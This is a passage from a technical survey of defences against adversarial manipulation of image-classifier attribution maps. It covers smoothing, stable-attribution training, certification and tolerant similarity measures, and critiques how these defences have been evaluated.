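Smoothing an explanation, training the model for stable attributions and certifying the explanation map all make it harder to change an explanation while the label stays the same, but none of them solves the problem. The certified guarantees cover only perturbations far smaller than those in published attacks, and the other defences have been tested against attacks that may not be the strongest possible. A more stable map can also help an attacker who wants to change the label without changing the explanation.

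### Should the map stay still or move?

A defence against explanation-changing attacks has to keep the map steady when the input changes slightly, but a detector of explanation-preserving attacks works only if the map changes when an attacker flips the label. The three-feature model's gradient map is the same at every input, so no attacker can change it, but a detector can't use it to spot an attack either.

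*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes the same point about explanations in general. A limit on how fast an explanation can change also applies when a small perturbation changes the prediction. For the same reason, *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) calls low sensitivity a debatable goal.

The conflict is greatest when a defence stabilises only the explanation. The classifier is then as easy to fool as before, and the explanation may change less when an attack changes the label. Training the model to be less sensitive to small perturbations makes both the label and the explanation harder to change.

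### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues compute a classifier's explanation on a copy in which softplus replaces every ReLU, without changing the classifier itself. They call this β-smoothing and found that a β of around 1 works well. Their limit on how far a gradient map can change is proportional to β, so a smaller β makes the limit tighter.

For the function that returns the larger of two features, swapping the values 0.6 and 0.5 reverses the ordinary gradient map, an $L_1$ change of 2. With smoothing at β = 1, the map changes by only 0.1, from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52). But the smoothed map explains a slightly different function, and it gives the two features nearly equal credit although the original function's output at either point depends on only one of them.

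SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input has almost the same effect. Averaged over random noise $\eta$, the slope of a ReLU is the probability that the noisy input is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with scale $1/\beta$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\text{ReLU}'(z + \eta)\big] = P(\eta > -z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta z}} = \text{softplus}_\beta'(z)$$

The logistic distribution looks much like the Gaussian noise that SmoothGrad uses. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the link between β-smoothing and SmoothGrad only for one-layer networks, but the two methods' maps also looked similar on deeper ones. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, and it typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

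Dombrowski and colleagues first smoothed the explanations of images manipulated by an attacker who did not expect smoothing. As they lowered β, which increases the smoothing, the original explanation maps reappeared. They then attacked the smoothed explanations directly. Both smoothing methods still made explanations much harder to manipulate, by about the same amount.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, measured how much smoothing helps on models trained in different ways. They averaged integrated gradients over random points in a ball around the input and compared the resulting attribution maps before and after an $L_2$ attack. Kendall's rank correlation in the table is based on how often two maps rank a pair of features in the same order.

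| Training of the model | Top-$k$ overlap, plain | Top-$k$ overlap, smoothed | Kendall, plain | Kendall, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Penalty on changes in integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Penalty on changes in the map's direction | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

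Smoothing helped on the standard model, but it made little difference or slightly hurt on the others. The training method mattered much more.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, alter the explanation method by changing the integration path. They replace the straight line from the reference to the input with a curve that stays close to realistic images, as learned by an autoencoder. They report much better resistance to attacks that try to produce a chosen explanation map. But they trained the classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the method isn't simply an add-on for an existing model.

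### Training for stable attributions

The penalty on integrated gradients in the table comes from Chen and colleagues' 2019 method. It resembles adversarial training, but the trainer looks for perturbations that change the attributions and penalises the change. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, argue that some changes do more harm than others. With $\phi_i$ as a feature's attribution and $\Delta\phi_i$ as its change, their penalty is

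$$\sum_{i \in P_1} |\Delta\phi_i| + \sum_{i \in P_2} |\phi_i\, \Delta\phi_i|$$

$P_1$ contains the features whose attributions move against their original sign, and $P_2$ contains those whose attributions move further in the direction of that sign. Suppose the attributions (1.0, −0.2, 0.2) all fall by 0.2. The first and third features each add 0.2 to the penalty, while the second, which becomes more negative, adds only 0.04.

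Sarkar and colleagues also reward maps that concentrate on a few pixels for the true class and spread out evenly for the strongest wrong class. Across four small image datasets, their method scored about 3 to 9% higher than earlier ones under Ghorbani and colleagues' attack. However, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that maps are easier to attack when an image has several important parts and the top pixels all sit in one of them.

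Boopathy and colleagues train the model to keep the maps of several classes stable, using their lower bound on how much the maps must change when a label flips. If the maps for the true class and the attacker's class can't change that much, the label can't flip, so stability protects the prediction as well. A defender doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will choose, so the penalty covers all of them, weighted by their softmax probabilities on the perturbed input:

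$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L_\theta(x, y) + \gamma \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_\theta(x, x + \delta)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ is the weighted change in the CAM maps. A second version instead picks $\delta$ with ordinary PGD on the classification loss, then penalises the change $\delta$ causes in the maps. The table shows results on MNIST, with all defended models trained using a budget of 0.3. "Accuracy" is measured under a 200-step PGD attack on the label. "Correlation" is Kendall's rank correlation between CAM maps before and after a separate attack on the explanation.

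| Training | Accuracy, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Accuracy, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | Correlation, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Correlation, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Adversarial training | 89.0% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Penalty on integrated gradients | 0.5% | 0% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Map penalty, true class only | 12.5% | 8.0% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Map penalty, all classes | 79.0% | 14.0% | 0.91 | 0.32 |
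| Map penalty, all classes, PGD version | 84.5% | 38.5% | 0.92 | 0.35 |

Including the wrong classes made a large difference. Within the training budget, the new method gave more stable maps than adversarial training but was slightly less accurate. It was more accurate only beyond that budget.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. At 8/255, the PGD version kept 29.0% accuracy and adversarial training kept 17.0%. But Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% under 20-step PGD at the same budget, so the adversarial training baseline here was weak. The undefended network also stayed at exactly 6% accuracy at every budget from 6/255 to 10/255. A larger budget should help the attacker, and better attacks reduce undefended CIFAR-10 networks to zero accuracy, so the attack used here probably missed some adversarial examples.

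### Training the explainer to react

Zhang and colleagues go the other way. Their adversarial interpretation distillation trains the mask-predicting network RTS to produce different maps for clean and attacked images. For each training image, they run ADV² to get $x'$ and add

$$-\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_1$$

to the explainer's usual loss. Lowering this term means increasing the distance between the maps. The classifier itself doesn't change.

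They added enough random noise to images to make the classifier misclassify 3% or 30% of a test set, then compared the new explainer with the original. On misclassified images, the new explainer's maps changed much more than the original's. When they ran ADV² against the new explainer, the attack could no longer keep the maps close to the clean ones, while maps of ordinary images stayed almost the same.

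This is useful for detecting label attacks, but it probably also makes it easier to change the map while keeping the label, because the explainer learns to react strongly to small perturbations. The training term also rewards any change in the map, so a map that changes under attack isn't necessarily a better explanation of the wrong label.

### Certifying the map

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change some property of the output. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify attribution maps one pixel at a time:

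1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and compute its attribution map.
2. Mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, 100 times in their experiments.
4. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it gets the same mark with a probability above $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.

The proof uses the fact that a perturbation $\delta$ only shifts the cloud of noisy images, and the shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original. If a pixel is important with probability $\tau$ before the shift, the probability afterwards is at least

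$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, so within that radius the majority verdict on the pixel can't change. The argument makes no assumptions about the network or the explanation method, and it covers attackers who know everything about the defence.

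With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the certified radius is 0.10. Changing all of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 12, or 120 times that radius (assuming pixels on a scale from 0 to 1). The certificate therefore doesn't cover perturbations of the size that ADV² uses.

Even at this radius, most gradient-based methods failed. Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. At the input layer, they could certify almost no pixels for gradients, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients or gradient × input. The random-mask method RISE did best, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation.

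All the methods did better at the network's last spatial layer, but on ResNet-18, gradients and guided backpropagation did so by producing nearly the same grid pattern for every image. The pattern was easy to certify but located objects no better than chance, so a high certification rate doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

Wang and Kong's certificate gives one number for the whole map, a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the smoothed maps of the original and perturbed inputs. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two maps and ignores their overall size.) Each smoothed map is an average over a ball of radius $r$, and the maps can differ only because of the parts of the two balls that don't overlap. If $M$ limits the size of the unsmoothed attributions, $h(x)$ is the smoothed map and $V$ is the volume outside the overlap divided by the volume of one ball, the bound is

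$$\cos\big(h(x),\ h(x + \delta)\big) \ \ge\ \frac{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2}{\sqrt{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2^2 + M^2 V^2}}$$

For large images, the bound is useful only if $r$ is large, because balls in many dimensions overlap very little. For an image with 150,000 values, two balls share half their volume only if $r$ is about 290 times the length of the perturbation. A larger ball strengthens the guarantee, but the average then includes inputs that look less like the original.

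*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes certifying a prediction and its explanation jointly, and having the system abstain when conditions differ too much from those it was tested under. For deep networks, the explanation part would also use randomised smoothing. The joint guarantee is statistical and assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data apart from a limited shift. An attacker can break that assumption by choosing inputs deliberately, so the certificate mainly protects against ordinary changes in the data.

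### Random noise is a weak test

Many evaluations of explanation stability involve no attacker. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to an input, measures the average change in the explanation, and combines the result with a fidelity score into a "Trust Score". Sarpong and Commey define another common measure, max-sensitivity, as the largest change in the attributions within a given radius of the input. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling. *FRInGe* (2026) uses ten random perturbations per image and states that the result isn't a worst-case bound.

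In the earlier 10,000-pixel linear example, an attacker moves the score by 1, while changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by 0.01, because most of them cancel out. Ten random draws, or even a thousand, would not come close to the attacker's result. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a max-sensitivity of 1.45 for plain gradients and 0.74 for SmoothGrad with 50 samples. This is therefore good evidence that SmoothGrad is steadier under noise, but weak evidence that it is harder to attack.

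An attacker who doesn't know about the defence is a poor test of it, because the attacker optimises against an explanation map the defended system doesn't produce, and the attack may fail for that reason alone. Carlini's attack on AmI showed how far a detector's performance can fall when the attacker takes the detector into account.

The defences above have had different amounts of this kind of testing:

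- **Smoothing.** Dombrowski and colleagues attacked the smoothed explanations directly. β-smoothing doesn't hide the gradient from the attacker, and in fact supplies the second derivative that a ReLU network lacks, so gradient masking is an unlikely reason for its success.
- **Stable training.** Sarkar and colleagues and Boopathy and colleagues ran white-box attacks on the trained models. Boopathy and colleagues also checked for two signs of masking, and found that accuracy fell as the budget and the number of steps increased. Passing such checks doesn't rule masking out, as Popovic and colleagues showed.
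- **Reactive training.** Zhang and colleagues attacked the retrained explainer, but with the same attack they had used to train it. An attacker with a different loss or a longer search might do better.

### When a map moves by one pixel

Top-$k$ overlap counts a pixel as preserved only if it is in exactly the same place. Suppose a map highlights a vertical line one pixel wide, and a perturbation shifts the line one pixel to the right. The overlap falls from 1 to 0, but a person would hardly notice the shift.

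Kamath and colleagues therefore propose measures that tolerate small shifts, which they call LENS. Let $S$ and $T$ be the top-$k$ pixels before and after the perturbation, and let $N_w(T)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $T$. One version of the measure is

$$\frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}$$

With $w = 0$ this is ordinary top-$k$ overlap. With $w = 1$, the shifted line scores 1.

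The change can reverse the verdict on an attack. When Kamath and colleagues re-scored Ghorbani and colleagues' top-$k$ attack on integrated gradients, the similarity rose from near 40% to above 90% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) with a tolerance of just one pixel. They also re-scored the effect of random noise on ImageNet maps, with a tolerance of three pixels:

| Explanation method | Standard model, top-$k$ | Standard model, tolerant | Adversarially trained, top-$k$ | Adversarially trained, tolerant |
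|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

For integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, which model looks more stable depends on the measure used. Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes attributions more robust on small datasets but not on large ones.

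Tolerance also raises the scores of unrelated maps, however, so the tolerant scores need a baseline. A tolerance of three pixels puts a 7 × 7 window around each top pixel. If the 1,000 top pixels of an ImageNet map were scattered at random, their windows would cover about 60% of the image, so two unrelated maps would score about 0.6, compared with 0.02 for ordinary top-$k$ overlap. Real maps are less scattered, which lowers the chance score, but GradientSHAP's 0.65 may still be much less impressive than it looks. On MNIST, with 100 top pixels and a tolerance of one, the same calculation gives nearly 0.7.

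Kamath and colleagues also tried putting the tolerant measure into the attack's objective, but the new attack did worse than the original on both measures. They take this to mean that attacks on tolerant measures need different ideas. The original attack did better on the tolerant measure without optimizing for it, so the new attack failed to find the best perturbation, and its result isn't evidence that the maps are safe.

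### What do readers notice?

Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, showing them pictures of flowers with two attribution maps each, one for the original picture and one for a version altered by random noise or an attack. Without revealing which was which, they asked whether the maps related to the picture and whether one was different. By their count, 70.37% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 29.63% with top-$k$ overlap.

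These figures overstate the case for the tolerant measure. An answer counted for top-$k$ overlap only if the person preferred the original map. All other answers counted for the tolerant measure, including those saying that the two maps were different but both related to the picture, so a person who noticed the change could count as evidence that it didn't matter. The sample may also have been small, because the percentages would fit 19 answers out of 27, though they would also fit the same proportion of a larger number.

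The survey suggests that many people don't see the original map as clearly better than the perturbed one, but it didn't cover decisions based on the maps. To find out whether an attack on an explanation does harm, researchers would have to give people a task, such as choosing where to take a biopsy, and compare the choices they make using clean maps with those they make using manipulated ones.
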